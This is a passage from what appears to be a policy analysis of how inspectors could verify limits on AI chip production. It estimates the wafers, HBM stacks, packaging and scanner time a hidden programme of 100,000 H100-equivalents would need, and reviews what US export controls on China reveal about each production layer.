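| Chip | Memory | Capacity | Bandwidth | Chips needed to hold 60 GB |
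|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Rubin | HBM4 | 288 GB | 19.2 TB/s | 1 |
| Nvidia H100 | HBM3 | 80 GB | 3.35 TB/s | 1 |
| Nvidia GeForce RTX 5090 | Graphics (GDDR7) | 32 GB | 1.8 TB/s | 2 |
| Qualcomm Cloud AI 100 Ultra | Mobile (LPDDR4X) | 128 GB | 0.55 TB/s | 1 |
| Groq LPU (first generation) | On-chip SRAM | 0.23 GB | 80 TB/s | 261 |
| Cerebras WSE-3 | On-chip SRAM | 44 GB | 21,000 TB/s | 2 |

Slow memory hurts text generation most. To produce each token (a word or piece of a word), a simple model reads all its weights and a stored record of the conversation so far. An H100 can read 60 GB about 56 times a second, and the Qualcomm card about 9 times. Each read can serve many users at once, so the Qualcomm card can still be useful, but every user waits longer for each token. Patel and colleagues conclude that bandwidth, rather than computing speed, limits most inference (running a trained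 model) on large language models.

Conventional training puts less strain on memory bandwidth because the chip processes many examples together and does many calculations with each number it fetches. But training needs enough memory to hold intermediate results, and fast links between chips. Graphics cards are weak on both. An RTX 5090 exchanges data with the rest of its machine at about 64 GB/s in each direction, roughly 1/28 of its memory bandwidth.

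In reinforcement learning, a model generates many attempts at a task and learns from the results. This is part of training but consists largely of inference, so slow memory hampers it too. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues call graphics and mobile memory unsuitable for leading language models partly for this reason.

TechInsights' *Q2 2026 Memory Technology Review* (2026) seems to suggest the opposite, since it assigns HBM to training, and graphics and mobile memory to inference and to devices outside the data centre. The two views are compatible if TechInsights is considering smaller models and cost-conscious buyers. A state trying to break a training limit would probably find graphics memory tolerable for early training but a serious handicap for reinforcement learning on a large model.

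Among the substitutes, graphics and mobile memory come from ordinary DRAM wafers, and counting those would not help a monitor. On-chip memory stores the model without using any DRAM wafers, so it is an exception to the premise that every route consumes both kinds of wafer.

Storing a model in on-chip SRAM takes many logic wafers instead of DRAM wafers. Groq's first chip measures about 725 mm² and was made on GlobalFoundries' 14 nm process, which needs no EUV. Holding a 60 GB model takes 261 of these chips, or three to four wafers. A secret programme could therefore run a large model without HBM, CoWoS or an EUV machine, but it would need hundreds of chips where a single H100 would hold the model.

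### Memory without EUV

DRAM suits DUV multi-patterning better than processors do. Its cells form regular parallel lines, which the film-based version of the method handles well, so memory makers could put off EUV longer than leading-edge logic makers.

CXMT is the clearest evidence. It earns a tenth of the world's DRAM revenue, even though ASML counts no EUV machines in China. In 2025, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues judged its DDR5 to be only a couple of years behind the leaders'.

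Micron also made DRAM without EUV until recently. Its first EUV generation is 1-gamma, according to Borecraft's *Micron is letting TSMC build custom base dies for HBM4E*. The previous generation, 1-beta, would support the company's HBM growth in 2026, according to an investor's notes on a Micron earnings call, *Q4 and Full Year 2025 Earnings Release and Analyst Call*. Both sources are second-hand, but together they imply that one of the three HBM makers was expanding output in 2026 on dies printed without EUV.

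Samsung and SK hynix already use EUV for some DRAM layers, and Micron expected 1-gamma to provide most of its DRAM output by mid-2026, according to MarketBeat (2026). An EUV register will cover a growing share of the newest memory, but it can't rule out that a state without EUV has HBM, because stacks of older DRAM generations are good enough to make it.

### Whether wafers or stacking limit HBM output

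The argument for anchoring verification on wafers extends to memory if wafers are the scarce part of HBM, but bonding tools deserve more weight than they get in that argument if stacking holds back a new maker.

For the established makers, much of the evidence favours anchoring verification on wafers. When they move wafers from ordinary memory to HBM, ordinary memory runs short. AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory* (2026) traces an estimated 50 percent rise in DRAM prices at the end of 2025 largely to this shift. If the makers had been short only of stacking capacity, they would have had wafers to spare for ordinary DRAM. According to 권, Samsung expects HBM4E and HBM5 to strain supply further because their dies are larger and need more wiring layers. Patel and colleagues judged in 2025 that yield loss was a bigger problem in wafer processing than in packaging, largely because the TSVs have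 to deliver enough power to the upper dies.

Nvidia's interest in shorter stacks is limited evidence that DRAM wafers are the bottleneck, because shorter stacks would help just as much if the bottleneck were bonding. SK hynix told analysts in October that customers were asking for more than twice what it could supply, and that some wanted fewer layers so as to get more stacks, according to 董's *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会* (2026). Going from twelve layers to eight gives 1.5 times as many stacks from the same dies, but it also cuts the number of joins in each stack by a third. Wang's *Nvidia shifts HBM4 mix toward 8-high as memory supply stays tight* (2026) lists heat and packaging yields among Nvidia's reasons alongside memory supply. The change may also be small, since *Nvidia всё же не будет экономить?* (2026) reports that DigiTimes later expected most Rubin products to keep twelve layers.

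CXMT's experience suggests that the later steps limit its HBM output more than the supply of DRAM wafers does. It makes ordinary DRAM in huge volume, yet its first eight-layer HBM3 had an initial yield of 25 to 30 percent. Only about 70 percent of those stacks then passed final testing, which leaves 18 to 21 percent. *80% брака. Китайцы сами освоили выпуск передовой памяти HBM3* (2026), which takes these figures from the Korean newspaper Chosun, attributes the losses mainly to joining the dies and forming the TSVs rather than to making the memory itself. A Reuters report, carried by The Standard as *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields*, puts CXMT's HBM3E yield at 20 to 30 percent, against about 70 percent at SK hynix. The sources are anonymous, but the two separate reports agree closely.

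The yield gap per layer is smaller than the gap per stack, because a single bad layer ruins the stack. If failures were independent and equally likely at each layer, an eight-layer yield of 27 percent would mean that about 85 percent of layers succeed, while a yield of 70 percent would need about 96 percent. CXMT would then have to cut its failures per layer to about a quarter, which depends more on process skill than on getting missing machines.

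A small programme could also avoid part of the difficulty by using shorter stacks. At 85 percent yield per layer, about half of four-layer stacks would work. SK hynix describes four dies as covering all sixteen of a stack's data channels, so a four-layer stack should lose capacity but keep its full bandwidth. A hidden chip with short stacks would hold less of a model, but its processor would receive data just as fast.

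At the top of the market, memory makers do depend on bonders, which lends some support to watching bonding tools. When Hanmi withdrew its engineers from SK hynix, Patel and colleagues estimated that within months, perhaps weeks, SK hynix would be unable to ship its main products. SK hynix had ordered bonders from a rival, ASMPT, but they did not work for its twelve-layer HBM3E.

A less ambitious entrant has more choice of equipment. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues consider the restricted Hanmi bonders "not that instrumental" for CXMT, since it can run older bonders more slowly at little extra cost. They consider TSV equipment more critical, and in their report on HBM, Patel and colleagues call it the main bottleneck in converting ordinary DRAM lines. But TSV equipment is an imperfect chokepoint too. CXMT could still buy advanced TSV machines from Japanese suppliers in 2025, and CSIS notes that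 US officials tried to leave TSV tools for older chips uncontrolled.

For memory, therefore, neither a wafer count nor a list of bonders is enough. TSV formation is the best single step to watch, because it separates HBM from ordinary DRAM and happens while the dies are still together on the wafer. At the three established makers, inspectors could count wafers at this step and compare the count with the numbers of stacks and base dies. The step is less useful for detecting hidden production, because its tools have several suppliers and other uses.

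The remaining protection is the time needed to develop HBM production. CXMT began work on HBM3E as early as 2024 and expected limited production around the end of 2026, according to The Standard. That is about two years, even with experienced engineers, large DRAM fabs and a stockpile of foreign tools, and CXMT still expected to discard most of what it made. A state with a DRAM industry could start from wafers that monitors had no reason to count, but a state without one would need much longer than CXMT unless it had already hidden a stock of finished stacks.

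## How many wafers and packages a hidden chip programme would need

A monitor can only notice a hidden programme at a given layer if the programme is large compared with the errors in that layer's declared figures. One such programme might want 100,000 H100-equivalents and build them as ordinary H100s.

The MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues would let owners keep 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored sites, and the programme has 6,250 times that limit. At half their peak 8-bit speed, its chips would reach the draft's ceiling of 10^24 training operations in under three hours. They would match the training of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, in about 11 hours, based on Scher and colleagues' estimate of roughly 4 × 10^24 operations. The programme is still modest by industry standards, since Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI alone has about 1.7 million H100-equivalents.

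### Logic wafers

A common approximation for the number of whole dies on a round wafer is

dies per wafer = πd²/(4S) − πd/√(2S)

where d is the wafer's diameter and S is the area of a die. The first term divides the area of the wafer by the area of a die. The second removes the partial dies along the edge. For a 300 mm wafer and the H100's 814 mm² die, that gives 86.8 − 23.4, or 63 whole dies.

Some of the 63 dies will have defects. In the simple yield model from the discussion of DUV, the yield for a given die size depends on the defect density. Cutress (2020), in *‘Better Yield on 5nm than 7nm’*, says that anything below 0.5 defects per cm² is usually good. Mature processes do much better, and TSMC has reported about 0.09 for its 7 nm process. At 0.1, a die of this size has the 44 percent yield found earlier, which gives 28 working dies per wafer.

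Packaging also destroys some good processor dies. At the 98 percent yield TSMC claims for CoWoS, 100,000 finished chips require about 102,000 good dies, which take about 3,650 logic wafers.

That is probably too high for an established fab, because it assumes the fab discards every defective die instead of switching off the faulty blocks. If the fab could switch off faulty blocks in half of the die's area, about two-thirds of dies would be usable and the total would drop to 2,400 wafers. The larger figure is safer for a programme that has no customers for its lower-grade chips and little experience of sorting them.

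### Memory, interposers and bonds

At five HBM stacks per chip, the programme needs 510,000 good stacks. If 70 percent of stacks work, roughly SK hynix's reported yield, it has to start assembling 730,000, using 5.8 million memory dies at eight per stack. By the same formula, a wafer holds 640 HBM3 dies of about 100 mm², of which 580 work at 0.1 defects per cm². The programme needs about 10,000 DRAM wafers, plus about 1,400 wafers for the base dies at the bottom of the stacks.

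Memory thus takes nearly three times as many wafers as the processors. Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis gave a similar ratio for much newer chips in a 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He estimated that a gigawatt of Nvidia's Rubin chips takes about 55,000 wafers at 3 nm, 6,000 at 5 nm and 170,000 DRAM wafers.

At about 20 interposers of 2,500 mm² per packaging wafer, 102,000 packages need 5,100 wafers. (The formula above would give only 15 per wafer because it undercounts large pieces. Drawing 50 mm squares on a 300 mm circle shows that 21 fit.) This interposer size is generous. The H100 has room for up to six HBM3 stacks, according to TechPowerUp, and six stacks and the processor together cover only about 1,500 mm², so a tighter layout would save wafers.

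Bonding tools have the largest workload. Attaching one processor and five memory stacks to each interposer takes about 600,000 placements, and stacking the memory dies takes another 5.8 million. About nine in ten placements therefore happen at the memory maker, before the stacks reach a CoWoS line.

### How large that is next to world output

Epoch AI's figures allow a rough estimate of world production. About 20 million H100-equivalents had been sold by the end of 2025, and Epoch AI thinks about 16 million of them were operational. Its *AI chips* reports that the computing power sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. If that rate held, sales in 2026 would be about 30 million H100-equivalents, or 2.5 million a month. The worked example would then equal a little over one day of world production.

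The estimate could easily be wrong by half. Most of Epoch AI's 90 percent intervals for sales of particular chips span a factor of about two, and the calculation carries a growth rate forward from the past. Two other figures suggest that it is at least the right order of magnitude:

- Broadcom, which makes Google's TPUs with TSMC, shipped about 2 million H100-equivalents of them in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI. That would be about a quarter of the total for the quarter.
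- Feith (2026), in *AI and the American Dream*, testimony to a US Senate committee, relays an estimate from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. It puts US production in 2026 at 6.89 million chips the size of Nvidia's B300, each worth a few H100s.

Capacity at each layer is harder to estimate. For CoWoS, TechSoda's *Cortex Advisory Research Note #3* cites TrendForce's forecast of 120,000 to 140,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026. The programme's 5,100 wafers are about 4 percent of a month's capacity at that level. For logic, Dwarkesh Patel used 150,000 wafers a month as a round figure for the whole 3 nm node in his interview with Dylan Patel. If one leading node is that size, the programme's 3,650 logic wafers are about 2.4 percent of a month's capacity.

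Nobody seems to publish a monthly count of HBM stacks. But nearly all HBM ends up on CoWoS wafers, and each wafer carries roughly 80 to 100 stacks regardless of package size, so the programme's share of stacks should also be 4 or 5 percent. Its share of gigabytes would be about half that, since an H100 stack holds 16 GB and a Rubin stack 36 GB. The programme's 10,000 wafers are probably less than 1 percent of a month's world DRAM output, since they are about 4 percent of what CXMT, with a tenth of the market, could process in a month of 2025.

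| Layer | What 100,000 H100s take | Share of one month's world capacity | Machine time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic wafers | 3,650 | About 2.4% of one leading node | 45 days of one EUV scanner |
| DRAM wafers | 10,000 | Probably under 1% of all DRAM | Up to a month of one EUV scanner, or none |
| HBM stacks | 730,000 started | 4–5% of stacks | About 25 months of one bonding tool |
| Packaging wafers | 5,100 | About 4% of CoWoS | Under 3 months of one bonding tool |

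A hidden programme would take a larger share of packaging and HBM capacity than of logic capacity, as one would expect, since packaging and HBM are used almost entirely for AI. But the difference isn't large, and these shares all assume that the programme does its work in a single month. Spread over a year, the same work would take 0.2 percent of leading-node capacity and 0.3 percent of CoWoS capacity.

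### Six weeks on one scanner

The EUV figure in the table is calculated from Patel's numbers. A 3 nm wafer goes through about 70 lithography layers, of which 20 use EUV. A scanner processes roughly 75 wafers an hour and runs about 90 percent of the time. The programme's 3,650 wafers need 73,000 EUV passes, which would take one scanner 1,080 hours, or 45 days. The H100's process is older than 3 nm and probably needs fewer EUV passes, which would make this a slight overestimate.

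Memory might add to the EUV scanner time. Patel estimates that a gigawatt of Rubin takes about 2 million EUV passes in total, which leaves nearly five passes per DRAM wafer after subtracting those for logic. At that rate, 10,000 DRAM wafers would occupy the scanner for another month. A programme that used older memory designs would need no EUV for its memory.

Forty-five days on one scanner is about 0.5 percent of a month's scanning time across the 314 scanners that ASML counts in use. That share will shrink if the number of scanners grows to about 700 by the end of the decade, as Patel expects.

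One scanner used only for AI chips for a year would make 590,000 passes, enough for nearly 30,000 wafers and about 800,000 H100s. A monitor who learned that one scanner was missing would therefore know that a state might be making AI chips, but not whether it was making none or 800,000 a year. Scanner use is also a weak indicator at a declared fab. Twenty scanners have 7,300 machine-days a year between them, and the programme needs only 45, far fewer than a fab loses to ordinary downtime.

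This is why counting scanners can detect a production capability but does not measure output. Patel makes essentially the same point about commercial production, where three and a half EUV machines, costing about $1.2 billion, are enough to supply a one-gigawatt data centre costing about $50 billion.

A state with one EUV scanner would still need a fab to use it in. About 50 other lithography layers use DUV, and Patel puts EUV at about 28 percent of the cost of a 3 nm wafer. A fab built around one EUV scanner would process about 2,500 wafers a month, which is small by TSMC's standards, but it would still need a clean room and a full set of machines from other suppliers.

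If a bonding tool takes ten seconds per placement and also runs 90 percent of the time, the programme's 6.4 million placements would keep one tool busy for 28 months, or 28 tools for one month. Micron was considering buying about that many from Hanmi in a single order. Ten seconds is a guess. Finishing in one month would take 8 tools at three seconds per placement and 83 at thirty seconds. At any of these speeds the programme needs far more bonding tools than EUV scanners, though bonding tools are much easier to buy.

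### The same programme on a 7 nm process

Suppose the state has no EUV machines and makes a chip like Nvidia's A100 with DUV multi-patterning. Three things change at once.

1. The programme needs more chips. At a little over three A100s to one H100, 100,000 H100-equivalents take about 317,000 finished chips.
2. Fewer dies work. If the extra steps double the defect density to 0.2 per cm², only about 19 percent of the A100's 826 mm² dies are good, or 12 per wafer.
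3. Each wafer takes longer to print. By the earlier estimate, one immersion scanner handles only about 12,000 wafers a year.

The programme would then need about 27,000 logic wafers, 7.4 times as many as before, which would take one immersion scanner 2.3 years. Seven of the several hundred scanners in China would take four months.

The other layers grow by a factor of 3.2 if every chip keeps five HBM stacks. But a designer could give each slower processor fewer stacks, in proportion to its speed, and the programme would then need no more memory than before. A designer can't reduce the logic requirement this way, so falling back to DUV increases demand most in the logic layer.

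Patel argues that the real penalty is larger because operations per second understate the gap between chip generations. Large models run across many chips at once, and data moves far more slowly between chips than within one. DeepSeek, for example, split a model across 160 GPUs to serve its users. Patel estimates that data moves at tens of terabytes a second or more within a chip, about one terabyte a second between neighbouring chips, and about 100 gigabytes a second between racks. For generating text from such models at 100 tokens a second, he puts the difference between Nvidia's Blackwell chips and the H100's generation at about 20 times, where rated speeds suggest two or three. A programme of 317,000 small chips would therefore do noticeably less work on a large model than 100,000 H100s.

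A new 7 nm design could recover part of this. Patel points out that it could use the low-precision number formats that Nvidia now designs for, and that Huawei has put two dies in one package. Still, the estimate of 27,000 wafers is better read as a minimum for inference on a large model than as a mid-range figure.

World capacity is also the wrong comparison for a state limited to DUV lithography. Feith cites estimates that Huawei will make only 62,000 to 160,000 B300-equivalents in 2026. If a B300 is worth about three H100s, the worked example equals between a fifth and half of Huawei's output for the year. A diversion too small to notice at TSMC would therefore be a large loss at SMIC. Epoch AI's data on chip components covers only 3 to 5 nm wafers at TSMC, so a 7 nm programme would not appear in it.

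### A cheaper package that fails half the time

If the state packaged the H100 on an improvised line where only 49 percent of packages worked, half of TSMC's rate, the programme would have to start 204,000 packages. Each failure would also ruin the parts inside, so every total would double.

| | H100-class, EUV | 7 nm-class, DUV, five stacks per chip | H100-class, packaging yield halved |
|---|---|---|---|
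| Logic wafers | 3,650 | 27,000 | 7,300 |
| DRAM wafers | 10,000 | 32,000 | 20,000 |
| Packaging wafers | 5,100 | 16,000 | 10,200 |
| Bonding placements | 6.4 million | 20 million | 13 million |
| Lithography for the logic | 45 days of one EUV scanner | 2.3 years of one immersion scanner | 90 days of one EUV scanner |

Avoiding CoWoS in this way therefore requires more logic wafers, which a wafer monitor tracks, unless the extra failures are all bad interposers caught before assembly. In that case, only the number of packaging wafers doubles. Even twice as many logic wafers would need only three months of time on one EUV scanner, which is unlikely to be enough to reveal the programme.

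Both setbacks together, DUV and a bad package, would take about 54,000 logic wafers, or 15 times the original figure.

### Which inputs matter most

Defect density moves the logic total more than anything else. The table keeps the H100's die and changes only that.

| Fatal defects per cm² | Working dies per wafer | Logic wafers needed | Time on one EUV scanner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 42 | 2,400 | 30 days |
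| 0.1 | 28 | 3,650 | 45 days |
| 0.2 | 12 | 8,200 | 102 days |
| 0.5 | 1 | 95,000 | 3.2 years |

The last row uses the level that Cutress calls the edge of a good process. That level is fine for a phone chip but close to useless for an 814 mm² die, unless the fab can switch off bad blocks. If it can do that over half the die, the number of wafers needed falls from 95,000 to about 12,000.

New processes start with much lower yields. AnandTech's *Early TSMC 5nm Test Chip Yields 80%, HVM Coming in H1 2020* describes a test chip of about 18 mm² on TSMC's 5 nm process, 80 percent of which worked. In the simple model, that means about 1.2 defects per cm². At that rate, a fab would get one flawless H100-sized die from every 400 wafers or so. The model is too harsh on large dies, because real defects tend to cluster and spoil fewer of them, but yields would still be much lower than on a mature process.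 A secret fab would begin somewhere near this point without outside help, so it could need many times as many wafers as a programme that diverted them from a mature TSMC line. It would probably respond by making small chiplets, which yield far better but need more bonding.

HBM yield matters nearly as much for memory. If overall yield is roughly 20 percent, as it was for CXMT's first HBM3 stacks, the programme needs about 35,000 DRAM wafers, and bonding time rises in proportion.

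A programme using Rubin, a newer design, would need fewer packages. Rubin performs about 5,000 TFLOP/s in FP16, according to Patel, so 20,000 packages would be enough. If each holds two processor dies as large as the H100's, the programme needs about 1,450 wafers at 3 nm and 18 days of EUV. A state able to divert the best chips would therefore leave the smallest trace. These totals exclude the server processors, network cards and switches that connect a cluster, most of which Nvidia is moving to 3 nm for Rubin.

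Measures of AI computing power are imprecise. The Institute for Progress estimates that the United States will produce 21 to 49 times as much AI computing power as China in 2026, assuming no chip exports to China and no smuggling. Much of that range comes from whether one rates Nvidia's Blackwell chips by their 4-bit or 8-bit speed.

### The size of the covert project in "AI 2040: Plan A"

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published "AI 2040: Plan A", a scenario it calls a recommendation, not a prediction. In it, the American and Chinese governments act together to delay superintelligence until 2040. In discussion after its release, the team gave chip numbers for one branch, in which a state runs a covert project with about 500,000 H100-equivalents. The world in that branch has about 200 million at the start of 2029, and roughly half of those go to AI research and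 development.

The hidden stock is thus 0.25 percent of the world's. The world total of 200 million is not excessive, since cumulative sales would reach about 310 million by then if Epoch AI's growth rate lasted. The team is not more worried because it thinks computing power drives progress, so a project with so little of it would advance slowly.

Making 500,000 H100s from scratch would take five times the worked example, or about 18,000 logic wafers, 50,000 DRAM wafers, 25,000 packaging wafers and seven and a half months of one EUV scanner. A single diverted scanner could support that output, but a new secret fab would fall far short of it in its first year. In the scenario discussed, however, the project diverts chips at the start instead of making them. The relevant check on such a project is the inventory on the agreement's first day, because the production layers of verification would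 detect nothing.

### What the totals leave open

These numbers don't measure the probability of detection. A diversion of 3,650 wafers might go unnoticed for years, or one technician might report it in the first week. The 45 days also cover only scanning, not the time needed to get a scanner, train a crew and raise the yield. Those delays would probably take up most of the schedule of any real programme.

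For some programmes the finished chips would be easier to find than the factory. A hundred thousand H100s draw 70 MW, and Epoch AI estimates that a data centre uses roughly twice as much power as its chips, so the total would be about 140 MW. A state that spread the chips over 20 sites of 7 MW would keep each site below the 10 MW at which Clymer's satellite classifier stopped working, but would lose some speed.

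One real diversion involved finished chips, not wafers, and fabs and packaging lines had recorded all of them as ordinary output. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had moved between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents to China by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000. Even the low end is nearly three times the worked example. Indictments and press investigations account for nearly 300,000, and Epoch AI thinks the true total is likely higher because much smuggling goes undetected.

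## What export controls on China have shown about each layer

Nobody has tried any of these anchors on a state that was hiding chip production from inspectors. The closest test is the American-led effort to keep advanced chips out of China. China is a rich state with a large electronics industry, and it has spent years trying to obtain AI chips while other countries restricted several layers of production. In 2019 the American and Dutch governments agreed to keep EUV machines out of China. The United States cut the Chinese technology company Huawei off from TSMC in 2020, restricted AI chips and the machines that make them in October 2022, and restricted HBM in December 2024.

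### How far the controls resemble verification

Export controls do not involve factory inspections. The US Commerce Department's export bureau mostly decides on licences and investigates afterwards, whereas a treaty monitor could read a fab's wafer records. The bureau covers trillions of dollars of trade with fewer than 600 employees, according to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* (2025). *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) adds that checking who really uses a chip inside China is very difficult even when a licence requires it. Some controls may have failed only because enforcers lacked the access that a treaty would provide.

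Huawei also had little reason to hide its output. It sells its Ascend AI chips openly and publishes their specifications. A secret programme would leave analysts with much less evidence.

Chinese developers could also buy foreign chips legally for much of this time. After the 2022 rules, Nvidia blew fuses on the A100 to slow its links to other chips, renamed it the A800, and sold it in China for about a year alongside a modified H100. In January 2026 the United States began to license sales of the H200, a later chip. Tang and Tran relay an estimate that China could buy almost a million H200s, more than twice the number of comparable chips its own fabs were expected to make that year. This legal access put China under less pressure to build its own supply chain than a full embargo would have.

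Most of the numbers come from a few analysts with anonymous sources, and some differ widely. US officials thought Huawei could make no more than about 200,000 advanced AI chips in 2025, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues at SemiAnalysis forecast 805,000 and said the officials' estimate was far too low. They seem to have made an error in claiming that China could get millions of Ascend dies each month from 20,000 wafers. That many wafers hold only about 1.6 million dies of that size, even before subtracting defective ones.

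### SMIC's wafers and borrowed machines

The loss of EUV slowed China's logic fabs but did not stop them. SMIC has made 7 nm chips with DUV multi-patterning since July 2021 at the SN2 fab in Shanghai, according to CSIS. *Fab Whack-A-Mole* (Patel, Ontiveros and Kundojjala, 2024) dates SMIC's improved 7 nm process to 2023 and puts China about five years behind in advanced logic. SMIC still had no 5 nm production at scale in 2026, seven years after the EUV ban.

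CSIS's sources put SMIC's 7 nm output at about 20,000 wafers a month around the end of 2024, with a target of 50,000 by the end of 2025. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues give a similar trajectory for 7 nm and finer: 45,000 at the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. The House committee wrote in 2026 that SMIC had yet to make advanced logic in production volume, which is hard to reconcile with either estimate unless "advanced" excludes 7 nm.

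Estimates of SMIC's yield also differ. The die in Huawei's Ascend 910B measures 666 mm², so a wafer holds about 80 dies. A source told CSIS that about 16 of them work fully, a yield of 20 percent. The *Financial Times* reported 40 percent in February 2025, but CSIS suspects that the newspaper's sources also counted dies that work at reduced speed.

SMIC's phone processors offer a rough check on estimates of the Ascend die's yield. CSIS puts the phone processors' yield at 50 to 70 percent. In the simple yield model, a 40 percent yield on the Ascend die implies 87 percent on a 1 cm² phone processor, and a 20 percent yield implies 79 percent. Both results are above CSIS's range, but the one based on the 20 percent Ascend yield is closer.

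SMIC's 7 nm production was limited by a lack of American machines for etching, deposition and inspection, not by lithography. According to CSIS, the company had enough immersion scanners in December 2024 for 85,000 wafers a month at 14 nm and finer, with about half of the scanners at SN2. SN2 could therefore have printed about 42,500 wafers a month, but it made 20,000. A monitor who estimated the fab's output from its scanners would have overestimated it by a factor of about two.

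SMIC found the missing machines inside China. Two Chinese chip companies, SiEn and Pensun, had bought American equipment after telling the sellers they would use it only for chips less advanced than 14 nm. The two companies had few customers, and some of the machines had never run. According to CSIS's sources, Huawei helped move this equipment, along with some from its own fab in Dongguan, to SN2. The parties negotiated the sale in late 2024 and completed it in early 2025.

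Patel, Ontiveros and Kundojjala had already described how such sharing could work, using the example of two SMIC buildings joined by a wafer bridge. By declaring that it made older chips, the unrestricted building could import any machine except a few types, such as EUV scanners. Wafers from the restricted fab could then cross the bridge to be processed on those machines. They inferred the sharing from the layout and SMIC's incentives, and gave no record of wafers crossing.

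They found similar neighbours elsewhere. Pengjin, an unrestricted start-up, was building across the street from PXW, a restricted maker of advanced logic, and Pensun's fab stood next to a SMIC site in Shenzhen. CSIS's later account supports the suspicion about Pensun, though the machines went to Shanghai rather than next door. Once a machine is in the country, its owner can move it to any fab, so a monitor would need each machine's serial number and regular visits to check its location. Sales records alone would have listed Pensun's machines correctly without showing SMIC's involvement.

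### Dies and memory bought in advance

After losing access to TSMC, Huawei ordered dies from it through Sophgo. Government officials told CSIS that TSMC made more than 2 million Ascend dies this way, and Patel, Kourabi and colleagues put the number above 2.9 million. At 80 dies per wafer, 2.9 million dies take at least 36,000 wafers, about ten times as many as the hidden programme of 100,000 H100s would need.

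An Ascend 910C contains two of these dies, and CSIS's sources estimated that about 75 percent of 910Cs survive packaging. A bank of 2.9 million dies would make about 1.1 million working chips. DeepSeek, the Chinese AI developer, reportedly found that a 910C delivers about 60 percent of an H100's performance when running models. At that rate, the chips would match about 650,000 H100s for running models, but far fewer for training.

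Huawei also needed high-bandwidth memory, and it had months of warning before the United States restricted exports. The Institute for Progress says the plan leaked almost six months before it took effect, while CSIS dates the leak to August 2024, about four months before. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues estimate that China obtained 13 million stacks, 11.4 million of them directly from Samsung. Samsung shipped 7 million of those in the month between the rule's announcement and its enforcement. CSIS's sources say only that Huawei had more than a year's supply, mostly from Samsung.

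These stocks lasted a long time. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues estimate that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascends in 2024, mostly 910Bs, and forecast 805,000 for 2025, including 653,000 910Cs. If a 910B uses one die and a 910C uses two, that output needed about 2 million dies, or 2.6 million if a quarter of packages failed. The TSMC dies alone would have covered it. SMIC's dies made the stock last longer. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues expected it to run out by about June 2026, roughly twenty months after researchers exposed the Sophgo orders.

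A monitor who counted only new wafers in China would have missed all of these dies. Huawei could have kept shipping packaged chips for two years while its fabs started no Ascend wafers. But the failure would have come from starting late and watching only one country, since TSMC had records of the wafers. A die bank cannot grow once wafer supply is cut, so stocks only delay the effect of a wafer control, by a year or two.

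The memory stock is harder to account for. By the analysts' figures, a 910C takes eight stacks, and a 910B presumably takes four. If so, the Ascends of 2024 and 2025 used about 8 million stacks, or 10.5 million including those lost in failed packaging, leaving 2.5 to 5 million of the 13 million. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues expected China to run out of stacks by the end of 2025, so other Chinese chip designers may have used the remainder. If they didn't, it would be enough for at least 300,000 more 910Cs.

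Samsung's shipping records and Huawei's packaging records could settle how much old stock remains. Without access to them, the uncertainty about that stock is as large as the forecast of new Chinese HBM for 2026. A treaty would face the same problem, and negotiating one would probably take far longer than the month in which 7 million stacks left South Korea, which would leave more time for stockpiling.

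### Chips smuggled after packaging

Chinese buyers also obtained finished chips, which bypassed every restriction on production. Using two methods, Epoch AI arrived at a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's AI computing power at that time.

The first estimate starts with the nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents in indictments and press investigations and scales that number up to account for undetected smuggling. Epoch AI assumed that investigators detect between 10 and 80 percent of smuggling, with a median of 25 percent, informed by detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. The median estimate is about 530,000. The second estimate multiplies the number of sellers in China's grey market by the number of chips each one sells, and gives about 700,000.

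The two results agree fairly well with each other and with earlier estimates. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents over the same two years. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because both ChinaTalk and Epoch AI's grey-market calculation build on the same 2024 work by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank.

Two cases make up almost 90 percent of the known total. In one, prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of sending $2.5 billion of Nvidia hardware to a front company. The other came to light through a comparison of deliveries with an inventory. Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia catalogued only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Nobody has proved where the other 50,000 went. A count at a fab or packaging line could not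 have revealed this gap.

### Who makes China's HBM

Estimates of Chinese HBM output in 2026 conflict. In September 2025 Patel, Kourabi and colleagues expected CXMT to make about 2 million stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs. The House committee wrote in 2026 that CXMT had not reached mass production, leaving China with "virtually no domestic supply". Later that year The Information reported in *China's CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* that the company had begun making HBM3E in small quantities. In *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory*, Tom's Hardware described this as risk production, meaning trial runs before a process is ready for customers, and thought mass production was possible in 2027.

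In late October, limited production was still up to two months away, according to one of the Reuters sources in The Standard. A month later, Downing (2026) found in *China's memory giants have a record year* that no Chinese maker was yet producing HBM in volume.

None of the later sources gives a number of stacks, and most concern HBM3E, so CXMT may have made more of an older generation. Even so, 2 million stacks in 2026 looks optimistic, and prices also suggest this. Chinese buyers pay several times the normal price for HBM through unofficial channels, according to The Standard. Huawei, Cambricon and two other Chinese designers raised their AI chip prices by 20 to 50 percent as memory costs rose.

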